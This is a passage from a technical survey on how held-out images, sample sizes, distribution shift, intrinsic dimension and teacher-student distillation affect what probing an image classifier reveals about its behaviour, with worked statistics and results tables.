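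A generated input that triggers the behaviour is firm evidence that the behaviour exists, as is a verifier's counterexample. A failed search is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the sampler may have missed a small region of such inputs or the decoder may be unable to produce them.

The number of examples says nothing about how often the behaviour occurs in use. If p(x) is the probability of receiving input x, and b(x) is 1 when the network shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the frequency in use is

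Σ p(x) b(x).

The samplers draw from a different distribution, chosen to make b(x) equal 1 as often as possible. They could therefore yield 500 examples of disagreement whether two classifiers disagree on a tenth of real images or on one in a billion. The proportions of different kinds of image within a sample don't measure how common each kind is in use, either. In the method of Kıral and colleagues, these proportions depend on G and τ. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán make their images differ from one another, so an unusual kind of volcano may take up as much of the sample as a common one. In principle, weighting each generated input by its probability in use divided by its probability under the sampler would correct the proportions wherever the sampler can reach, but nobody can write down an image's probability in use.

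Kıral and colleagues deal with this by forming a hypothesis from generated images and testing it on real ones. They generated images that ResNet50, a widely used photograph classifier, labels as goldfish, and noticed that the images consistently contained orange. This suggested that the classifier relies on colour. To test this, they converted real goldfish photographs from a validation set to greyscale or altered their colour channels, then ran the classifier on them.

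## Held-out images as a sample of the inputs of interest

Kıral and colleagues tested their guess about colour on real goldfish photographs because they expected the result to hold for other photographs of goldfish. Most evaluations of image networks make the same step, from a collection of held-out images to the images that people will give the network. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The investigator wants an average, such as an error rate, over the inputs the network will receive in use.
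2. Those inputs follow the data distribution.
3. The held-out images are independent draws from the data distribution, and the network does not depend on them.

If all three are true, an average over n held-out images estimates the average in use with a standard error of σ/√n, however many pixels the images have. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that this inference from a test set to future examples underlies "essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

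Not every investigator wants such an average. Liu and colleagues wanted counts over all possible images, each weighted equally, and no collection of real digits can provide those. Held-out images need labels only for measuring how often the network is right. Unlabelled images are enough to measure how often a score exceeds 0.9, or how often two networks disagree.

### Why training images will not do

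The third premise excludes training images because networks can fit them perfectly. Benjamin and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks that all did so. An investigator who probed these networks with their training images would estimate that they never disagree, and could not tell whether they make the same mistakes on new images.

Testing on more of the training images does not help, because the error is systematic. A program that stored every training image with its label and output "cat" for any other image would score 100% on a training set of any size, but only 10% on new images if cats were one of ten equally common classes.

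### The distance between two functions

Benjamin and colleagues define the distance between two networks f and g by

‖f − g‖² = E |f(x) − g(x)|² ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|².

E is the average over inputs x from the data distribution, and |f(x) − g(x)|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs for one input. The sum on the right estimates this average from N examples, and the distance is the square root of the average. The average weights each input by how likely it is under the data distribution, so two networks that differ only on static are at distance zero.

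To see how many examples the estimate needs, Benjamin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies of it during training. They measured how far the network's function moved in a single parameter update, in a full pass through the training data, and since the start of training. They repeated the measurements with different numbers of validation images and calculated 95% bounds from the variation between images.

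For single updates, the variation between images grew in proportion to the distance, so a fixed number of images gave a similar percentage error throughout training. A few hundred images were usually enough for an estimate within a few percent, but estimating the movement between successive passes took closer to 1,000. The variation was somewhat larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

These numbers are about what we would expect from the standard error. Suppose the standard deviation of the squared difference across images equals its mean. With 400 images, the standard error is 1/20 of the mean, so the 95% interval extends about 10% either side. Taking the square root halves the percentage error, so the distance is accurate to within about 5%.

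The measurements also showed changes that neither the test error nor the parameters would have revealed. The network's function kept changing after its test error levelled off, at about 60 passes. For most of training, passes that moved the parameters further tended to change the function less.

A small sample can also be enough to preserve a function. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They stored 1,024 examples, divided equally among the earlier versions, and penalised changes to the network's outputs on them. By the eighth version, they had only about 146 examples of each earlier one. The network still retained its performance on the first version better than one that retrained on the same stored examples, though a method that stores information about the parameters did better.

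*Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the distance between networks without storing examples. It uses the mean and covariance of the inputs and the fraction of training inputs on which each ReLU is active. In experiments on forgetting, this method was competitive with methods that store many examples. The investigator can choose how the distance compares two outputs. Squared differences suit networks that predict quantities, and a measure of the difference between two probability distributions suits classifiers.

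A few hundred images suffice partly because the outputs of two classifiers correspond. If the third output is the score for "cat" in one network, it is in the other too. Hidden units have no such correspondence. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, study a distance that first rotates the activity of one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible. With many units and few inputs, the rotation can overfit the sample, as a network can overfit its training images, and the two networks then seem closer than they are. Their upper bound guarantees the same accuracy only if the number of inputs quadruples each time the number of units doubles. They also construct a case in which the number of inputs must at least double.

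### Two sample-size calculations

Suppose two networks give different labels to 40 of 400 held-out images. The estimated disagreement rate is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 percentage points, either side of the estimate, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 3,500 images.

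This calculation fails if the investigator sees no disagreements or no errors, because the estimated standard error is then zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If none of 10,000 images produces a failure, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a classifier that processes a million images a day could still fail 300 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million images would take about three million images without a failure. Rare outputs of language models present the same difficulty.

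A test set can also miss a whole kind of image. If one in 10,000 images in use is of a kind the network always gets wrong, a test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

### The same networks on other inputs

A function distance depends on the input distribution as well as on the two networks. *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they give different labels to an input drawn from a stated distribution. For two tiny networks with inputs from a square, the distance was 14.0% when the inputs followed a bell-shaped distribution around the centre and 8.3% when they were uniform. The inputs on which the two networks disagreed must lie relatively close to the centre, where the bell-shaped distribution has more of its weight.

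Descriptions of a network's hidden units also depend on the inputs. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) mapped which groups of units influence one another in small networks that sort points into four quadrants. In one hand-built network, the maps made from inputs in the four quadrants had no link in common.

The effect is large for real image classifiers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other random choices. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on another photograph collection. They then compared how often pairs of copies disagreed on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set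 of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Network | All ImageNet classes | ImageNet, only classes in ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

The last two columns give the fair comparison because they cover the same 113 classes. Moving to ObjectNet doubled the disagreement between copies of ResNet-50 and nearly tripled it for BiT. Lower accuracy probably explains part of the increase, since two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong. The ResNet-50 copies were right on only 25.9% of ObjectNet images.

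The copies had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points for ResNet-50. Two copies with nearly equal accuracy still gave different labels to about one ImageNet image in six. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the test images, the average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

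D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many functions fit the training data and score equally well on the held-out set, and the random seed determines which one training produces. Those functions can behave differently on inputs that are rare in the held-out set.

They found the same problem in a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in some of their starting parameters, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set. They also checked the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs. The two copies' calibration was nearly the same on images from the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on images from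 the new one.

The held-out averages remain valid for the distribution the images came from. If a hospital plans to use the new camera, the investigator can collect images from it and average over those, with the same standard error of σ/√n. D'Amour and colleagues call evaluations on specially designed inputs stress tests. One kind draws inputs from a deliberately different distribution, such as ObjectNet. Another divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares the results. A third changes one input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes as it should, which is close to what Kıral and colleagues did with their goldfish.

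Every group or condition needs a large enough sample of its own. D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier of skin conditions on about 4,000 images grouped by skin type. One type had only 109 images, so an accuracy near 50% on those images would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. They considered this group too small to characterise reliably.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, cites stress tests in medical imaging, clinical prediction and language tasks. The remedy it explores is to build clinicians' experience into a model so that the data alone do not determine the model's behaviour. Like a stress test, this requires someone to know in advance which behaviour matters.

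### New images from the original recipe

The camera example involves an obvious change of inputs. Recht and colleagues tested a milder case. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tried to keep the data distribution the same by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection as the original dataset. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images from a similar period and paid online workers to select the ones that showed each class, using instructions based on the originals.

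Across a wide range of existing classifiers, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of at most 1 point either side, so sampling error cannot explain the drop.

Recht and colleagues separate the possible causes by writing the difference in error as a sum:

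L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L is a classifier's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they came from. The first bracket is the effect of fitting classifiers to the old test set through repeated use. The second is the effect of any difference between the distributions, and the third is random sampling error in the new set.

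The evidence from Recht and colleagues points mainly to a difference between the distributions. They built three ImageNet test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool of Flickr photographs and checked the images for labelling errors. The workers who selected images did not always agree, and the share of workers who chose an image mattered greatly.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
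|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten images per class with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets are reasonable samples of correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy differs between them by about 14 points. This difference is many times larger than the sampling error, and collecting more images by any one of the three methods would not reduce it. ImageNet's "data distribution" is therefore not defined precisely enough to settle which accuracy is correct.

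Trying to match the original shares may itself have made the images harder. About ten workers judged each candidate, so an image that most workers would reject could occasionally receive a high share by chance. If the Flickr pool contained more weak candidates than the original test set, the images that matched on measured share would include more of these.

Comparisons between classifiers held up much better than the accuracies themselves. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on either new test set. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that every classifier has a skill s, and that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. The accuracy is then

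Φ((s − m) / √(t² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If a new test set has a higher average difficulty but the same spread, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier, and the ranking stays the same.

The reported accuracies roughly fit this pattern. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 0.31 in the argument of Φ. For the best classifier, the corresponding drop was 0.36. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration, not an established explanation, but it shows how changing the test set can alter every score without changing which classifier scores highest.

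This is only partly reassuring about the premise that inputs in use follow the data distribution. The held-out set is probably reliable for choosing between two quite different classifiers, but estimating how often one classifier will fail requires images collected the way its users will collect them. The ResNet-50 copies also show that when classifiers have nearly identical held-out scores, their ranking by those scores is a poor guide to their ranking on corrupted images.

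### Reusing the test set

The argument also requires the network to be independent of the held-out images. Researchers weaken this independence when they try many designs and keep the one that scores best on these images, because the choice of network then depends on the images even though the network never trains on them.

Choosing from a fixed list does limited harm. By Hoeffding's inequality and the fact that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, all k networks on the list have test accuracies within

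√(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

of their true accuracies with probability at least 95%. For one network and 10,000 test images, this margin is 1.4 points. For a million networks it is 3.0 points. The margin grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

In practice, researchers design new networks after seeing how earlier ones scored, so nobody fixes the list in advance. The bound then has to cover every network they might have built in response to any possible score. Recht and colleagues suggest that the number of such networks may still be manageable, because researchers train networks in similar ways on the same data. They also cite Blum and Hardt, who showed that limiting how competitors interact with a test set can allow many evaluations without making the scores unreliable.

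Researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet intensively for almost a decade, which makes them good datasets for checking whether reusing a test set does damage. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If later classifiers had improved mainly by fitting the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

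This is strong evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting to the test set, in which later classifiers only appear to be better. But Recht and colleagues point out that reusing the test set could have raised all the old scores by a similar amount, which would leave the comparisons intact. Testing for that would require a second set of images drawn at the same time as the first and kept hidden for years, and they knew of no such set for either collection.

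The same care applies to describing a network's behaviour. If an investigator looks through 1,000 held-out images, notices that the network seems to fail on dark backgrounds, and then measures the failure rate on the same images, the result will tend to exaggerate the pattern. Measuring the rate on a second set of held-out images avoids this bias.

### Sampling natural images without covering them

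So far the number of pixels has not mattered, because estimating an average does not require covering the input space. But real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so one could ask whether a held-out set covers it.

The answer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the images, the number of variables needed to describe how they differ. Photographs of one rigid object on a turntable, with the camera and lighting fixed, have an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many pixels they contain, because the turntable's angle determines every pixel. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated this number for several standard image collections.

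Their method uses the distances between images. If images are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the number within a distance r of a given image grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many neighbours when d is 1 and 128 times as many when d is 7. For an image x whose jth nearest neighbour is at distance Tⱼ, the estimate is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(Tₖ / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j from 1 to k − 1.

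The estimate is higher when the neighbours' distances cluster more tightly just below Tₖ. Pope and colleagues combine the estimates by averaging their inverses over the images and inverting the result. They tried several values of k, the number of neighbours, so the table below gives ranges.

| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Grid with 2 values per variable | Grid with 10 values per variable |
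|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 | 10^7 to 10^13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million | 10^13 to 10^26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 67 million to 9 × 10^12 | 10^26 to 10^43 |

These grids are far smaller than grids over all pixels, but at a useful spacing they still have more points than any collection has images. MNIST's 10,000 test images are roughly enough to fill a grid with two values for each of 13 variables. A grid that coarse for ImageNet would need 67 million images, even with the lowest estimate of the number of variables. Real images also cluster around common subjects, so a random sample leaves larger gaps than a grid of the same size.

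Pope and colleagues checked their method on images from a generator, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. When they fixed all but ten of the numbers at zero, the estimates settled near 10. They could not check the estimates for real photographs. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood and that they vary smoothly with the underlying variables, and nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

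More recent work suggests that the estimates are much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later researchers found that maximum-likelihood methods, which include the nearest-neighbour formula, severely underestimated the dimension. It gives a newer method's estimates as 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. With only two values per variable, a grid would then need about 7 × 10^19 images of ones and 6 × 10^45 images of nines.

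The newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. One of them relies on how noise thins out a crowded region. Suppose the images lie on a surface with d dimensions in a space of D pixel values. Noise with standard deviation s spreads them into the D − d directions that lead off the surface, so the density p at a point on the surface falls in proportion to s^−(D−d), and

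ln p ≈ −(D − d) ln s + constant.

Measuring how fast ln p falls as ln s increases gives D − d, and therefore d. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, note that the original proof for an estimator of this kind assumed flat surfaces, which they call a "highly unrealistic assumption". *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) still describes direct estimation for natural images as difficult. The true values of d remain uncertain, but all of these estimates lead to the same conclusion about coverage.

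Intrinsic dimension seems to matter more than the number of pixels for learning as well. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on generated pictures of two dog breeds and varied how many of the generator's inputs were free. With more free inputs, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16×16 to 256×256 pixels had little effect. The 2026 experiments in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* showed a similar pattern for diffusion models, which produced better images when the training data had an intrinsic dimension of 10 rather than 100. The gap persisted as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

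These results help explain how networks can learn from so few images, but they do not imply that a held-out set shows a network's output on every natural image. Probing a network with 10,000 photographs gives an accurate estimate of its average output over the region they came from, even though almost all of that region is far from any probed image.

### Inputs that someone chooses in order to cause a failure

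An average over the data distribution is the wrong quantity if someone is trying to make the network fail. An adversarial input is one made to cause a failure, often by changing a real image so slightly that people hardly notice. A failure on one natural image in a billion matters little to ordinary users, but an attacker who can find it can use it every time.

Recht and colleagues note that adversarial changes have to be finely tuned, and that networks are much more robust to random changes of the same kind. To see why, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with a weight of magnitude w, and an attacker may change each pixel by ε in either direction. If the attacker chooses every direction to raise the score, it rises by 784εw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √784 · εw = 28εw.

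The tuned change is 28 times as effective as a typical random one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random change has less than a 10^−42 chance of achieving even half the tuned effect. For a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the tuned change is 388 times as effective as a typical random one. A ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum within any region where none of its units switches on or off, so the same reasoning applies to small enough changes.

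Adding random noise to held-out images will therefore almost never reveal these failures, and the images themselves include none unless an attacker contributed to the collection. Covering the whole region of natural images would also miss some, because a tuned change can move an image out of that region. The investigator needs a search that uses the network's slopes, like the guided samplers for images, or a proof that covers every small change, like the ones for the ACAS Xu networks.

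In the one case that Recht and colleagues tried, protection against adversarial changes did not make a network more reliable on new photographs. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel and ran it on their new test set. Its accuracy fell almost exactly as much as the trend for the other classifiers predicted.

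## Training a copy: which queries carry a network's behaviour over

Another way to test a probe set is to train a second network only on the probe inputs and the original network's outputs for them. Researchers call the original network the teacher and the copy the student. If the student then behaves like the teacher on other inputs, the recorded outputs and the student's own design were together enough to reproduce that behaviour. If it does not, the inputs may have been poorly chosen, or the student may be too small or badly trained.

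Engineers usually train copies to replace a large, slow model with a small one, which they call compression or distillation. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, describes the training as choosing the student f that minimises

E [ ℓ(t(x), f(x)) ], with x drawn from q.

Here t is the teacher, ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, and q is the distribution of the training inputs (the queries). A flexible enough student reaches the minimum only by matching the teacher on every input q can produce. In principle, random noise that can produce any image would therefore work as well as photographs. In practice, the student is small and the queries are limited, so q affects where the student matches the teacher well.

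### Three sources of artificial inputs

In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to compress ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of classifiers. The ensemble could label as many inputs as they could supply, so they compared three ways of generating inputs.

The simplest way to generate queries is to draw each variable independently from the values it takes in the real data, but this loses every relation between variables. Suppose the data have 20 variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, arranged in ten pairs that always match. Only about one independent draw in a thousand has all ten pairs matching.

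A naive Bayes estimate, which Lowd and Domingos developed as a general way to model probabilities, can keep some of these relations. It describes the data as a mixture of components:

p(x) = Σ_c P(c) Πᵢ p(xᵢ | c).

One generates an input by picking a component c and then drawing each variable independently within it. With a single component, this is the simplest method. Reproducing the ten pairs exactly would take 1,024 components, one for each allowed pattern. Papamakarios calls the estimate weak and reports that it underperformed in the 2006 comparison.

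The third method, MUNGE, alters real examples. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a programmer's account with code, gives it three settings besides the data: how many synthetic examples to make per real one, a probability p, and a number s that controls the spread of new values. The method works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the real examples, without their labels.
2. Take an example e and find its nearest neighbour e′.
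3. Go through the variables one at a time, changing each with probability p. If the variable is a category, swap the two examples' values. If it is a number, replace the value in e with a random draw centred on the value in e′, and the value in e′ with a draw centred on the old value in e. Both draws have a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two values divided by s.
4. After treating every example this way, add the altered copy to the synthetic set and start again from the real data.

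If e has the value 40, its neighbour e′ has 44 and s is 2, the new value for e is drawn from around 44 and the new value for e′ from around 40, both with a standard deviation of 2. Because neighbours are similar, the exchange preserves most relations. Suppose, in the ten-pair example, that e and e′ differ in only one pair. With p = 0.2, the two values in that pair stay equal 68% of the time, and the exchange cannot make the values in the other nine pairs unequal.

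Buciluǎ and colleagues report that they could usually compress ensembles without significant loss in performance. MUNGE also performed well against a newer method in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Fusi and Mackey, 2018). The paper compared it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce examples that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The teachers were random forests of 500 decision trees each, and the student was a single tree.

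On physics data with 100,000 training examples, the student was right 62.7% of the time when its queries were the teacher's training examples, 69.5% with MUNGE and 69.6% with the GAN. With only 1,000 training examples, MUNGE did slightly better than the GAN, at 60.3% to 59.0%. The researchers had tuned MUNGE's settings on the test data, which gave it a small advantage.

### Digits, generated digits and noise

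Papamakarios made a similar comparison for images. His teacher was an ensemble of 30 networks trained on MNIST, and his student was a single network with about 400 times fewer parameters. He used three sources of queries: the MNIST training images, samples from a generative model (NADE) trained on those images, and random noise. He then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

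| Queries | Student accuracy, all 60,000 images | Student accuracy, a tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 97.46% | 94.63% |
| Images from NADE | 97.60% | 96.64% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.98% | 85.04% |

The teacher scored 98.67% on the test images. Generated images made no clear difference to the student's score with the full dataset but raised it by two points with the smaller one. NADE had also learned from only 6,000 digits, so it had no extra information about handwriting, but it could supply new images for the teacher to label instead of repeating the same 6,000.

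More surprisingly, a student trained on noise still classified about nine in ten digits correctly. Papamakarios drew each pixel of the noise inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and only 34% of such draws fall in that range, so in practice none of the noise inputs was a possible image.

If the teacher were linear, with each score a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant, its outputs on 785 noise inputs would almost certainly determine every weight and constant, and the copy would be exact on digits too. A real classifier is not linear, but some of the structure that governs its output on noise probably also applies to digits. A model fitted to the outputs on noise can therefore extrapolate, whereas an average of those outputs describes only the behaviour on noise.

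Extrapolating from noise took many queries. The noise inputs don't depend on the amount of handwriting data, so the drop in accuracy to 85.04% presumably comes from the shorter training. Papamakarios trained for the equivalent of 40 passes through the data, which is 2.4 million inputs for the full set and 240,000 for a tenth of it. Accuracy still seemed to be rising when training ended.

He also trained students to match the slopes of the teacher's outputs with respect to every pixel, instead of the outputs themselves. With 6,000 real digits, this raised accuracy from 94.63% to 96.36%, because each query gave far more information. With all 60,000, matching slopes did slightly worse than matching outputs. On noise it did much worse, and more queries reduced its accuracy further, from 75.17% after the shorter training to 63.98% after the longer one.

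### New images instead of training images

Liu, Fusi and Mackey tested generated images on CIFAR-10, where copying is harder. They generated new images throughout training, mixed them with the teacher's training images, and chose the proportion using a validation set.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student alone | Copy, training images | Copy, training and GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
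| NIN | LeNet | 78.1% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 5-layer network | 94.2% | 78.8% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

"Student alone" means a student trained on the true labels without a teacher. These students did not copy the teacher's labels but its probabilities, softened by a temperature T. With scores zⱼ, the softened probability of class j is

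e^(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T).

Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% when T is 1, and about 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 5. The softer probabilities make it easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

The training images were worse queries than the mixture because the teachers had overfitted them. Every teacher classified all of its training images correctly but was far less accurate on test images, so its scores on the training images were not typical of its scores on new ones. In a version of the NIN experiment where the student was trained to match raw scores, the training images were the best queries for about the first ten passes. After that, the student continued to match the teacher more closely on those images, but its test accuracy stopped improving.

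Copying a teacher also tolerates imperfect images better than training on class labels does. If a generator set to produce a cat makes something unrecognisable, the label "cat" is wrong, but the teacher's output on that image is by definition the correct target for a copy. Liu, Fusi and Mackey confirmed that the mixtures of real and generated images that improved the copies made the student less accurate when it trained on class labels alone. Images from a poorly trained GAN still greatly reduced the copy's accuracy.

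They also turned the procedure into a score for a set of synthetic images D:

score(D) = (acc(D) − acc₀) / (acc(real) − acc₀).

Here acc(D) is the test accuracy of a student trained only on D and the teacher's outputs, and acc₀ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, real images scored 0.96 and images from a weak GAN scored 0.01.

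The researchers trained a good CIFAR-10 generator further, solely to produce images that would be classified with high confidence, and its images became visibly unrealistic. The copying score fell as the images got worse, but the Inception Score, a popular alternative that relies on another network's predictions, rose.

### Photographs of other things

Sometimes the original images are no longer available, but others are. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) reports promising results from copying with images outside the original dataset. In *Distillation from heterogeneous unlabeled collections*, Begon and Geurts (2022) measured how much the choice of image collection matters when copying a CIFAR-10 teacher with 94.11% accuracy.

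| Queries | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 94.15% |
| Related photographs (Tiny ImageNet and STL-10) | 92.17% |
| Related photographs and unrelated images | 91.46% |
| Unrelated images (digits, clothing and house numbers) | 72.24% |

Using other photographs of similar things lowered the student's accuracy by only two points. Images of digits, clothing and house numbers gave much lower accuracy, but random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. In these experiments the student copied the teacher's last layer of internal features, 2,048 numbers per image, and not just its ten outputs. For the mixed collection, copying only the outputs lowered the accuracy to 89.26%.

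Begon and Geurts also tried to pick out the useful images. The ideal weight for each image is again its probability in the original data divided by its probability in the collection. This ratio is unknown, so they estimated it from signs that the image resembled the original data, such as the teacher's highest score for it, and drew images with higher estimates more often.

A mild preference sped up training on the mixed collection. A tenth of the way through, the average accuracy was 77.5% instead of 69.1%, though the final accuracies were close. On related photographs alone, a strong preference cut the final accuracy from 92.17% to 74.10%, because the student rarely or never trained on many of the images. A network's confidence is also an unreliable sign of familiarity. The MNIST classifier, for example, gave static more extreme scores than real zeros. Begon and Geurts found that a combination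 of several signs worked better than the highest score alone.

### Inputs computed from the teacher

An experimenter can also generate queries using only the teacher. The obvious method starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the teacher assigns high probability to a chosen class, but such inputs can lie far from the boundary between classes. Suppose a teacher with one input switches from class A to class B at 0.3. Queries at −10 and 10 show only that the boundary lies somewhere between them, while queries at 0.29 and 0.31 locate it to within 0.02.

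Braun, Mundt and Kersting argue in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access* (2024) that queries should lie near the decision boundaries of the network being copied, the teacher, and do not need to resemble the data. Their method, CAKE, starts with noise images and assigns each one a class. It then adjusts the pixels so that the teacher predicts the assigned class, the teacher's scores for images of different classes move closer together, and neighbouring pixels differ less. It varies the step size to spread the images along the boundary.

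Other methods use traces of the training data inside the teacher. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's activity during training. Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, adjust a batch of noise images until they produce similar statistics. If the batch produces mean m and standard deviation s, the mismatch for each channel is

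ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2,

which is zero when m = μ and s = σ. They report a negligible loss of accuracy compared with using the original training set. Their students, however, were lower-precision versions of the teacher itself, and so started out close to it.

Braun and colleagues collected results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. DeepDream mainly maximises confidence. DeepInversion, in the table below, also matches the stored statistics, and its adaptive version takes the student into account as well.

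| Source of queries | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepInversion | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| CAKE | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| DeepDream | 95.4% | 30.0% |

Queries near the boundary did far better than queries the network classified confidently, but worse than queries that imitate the training data's statistics. CAKE's results also suggest that resemblance to photographs helps, although its images still do not look like real photographs. In a separate set of runs, adding the preference for smooth images raised the student's accuracy from 42.5% to 71.0%, the largest gain from any component. CAKE does not need batch-normalisation layers, so it works with more kinds of network.

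*Learning Student Networks in the Wild* (2021) argues that images generated from a teacher network are often too flawed for a student trained on them to match the teacher, especially on large datasets. It recommends collecting unlabelled images instead.

The student's design also affects these results. On MNIST, Braun and colleagues copied between four types of network with similar parameter counts and accuracy. Copying usually worked well when the teacher and student were of the same type, but copies from a ResNet to other types were generally poor. A low score with one type of student is therefore weak evidence against the queries, and low scores with several types would be stronger evidence.

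### Accuracy and fidelity

All these scores are accuracies, which compare the student's outputs with the true labels. A test of copying should instead measure fidelity, meaning how often or how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. Higher accuracy can mean lower fidelity. When Begon and Geurts copied only the outputs on CIFAR-10 images, the student reached 94.97% accuracy and its teacher 94.11%, so the student must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 0.86% of the images.

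The accuracies of the teacher and student put limits on fidelity. If the teacher's accuracy is a and the student's is b, the proportion of test images on which their labels differ is at least |a − b|. It is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ.

| Teacher and queries | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
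| MNIST ensemble, training images | 98.67% | 97.46% | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| MNIST ensemble, noise | 98.67% | 91.98% | 6.7% to 9.4% |
| NIN on CIFAR-10, training images | 78.1% | 71.0% | 7.1% to 50.9% |
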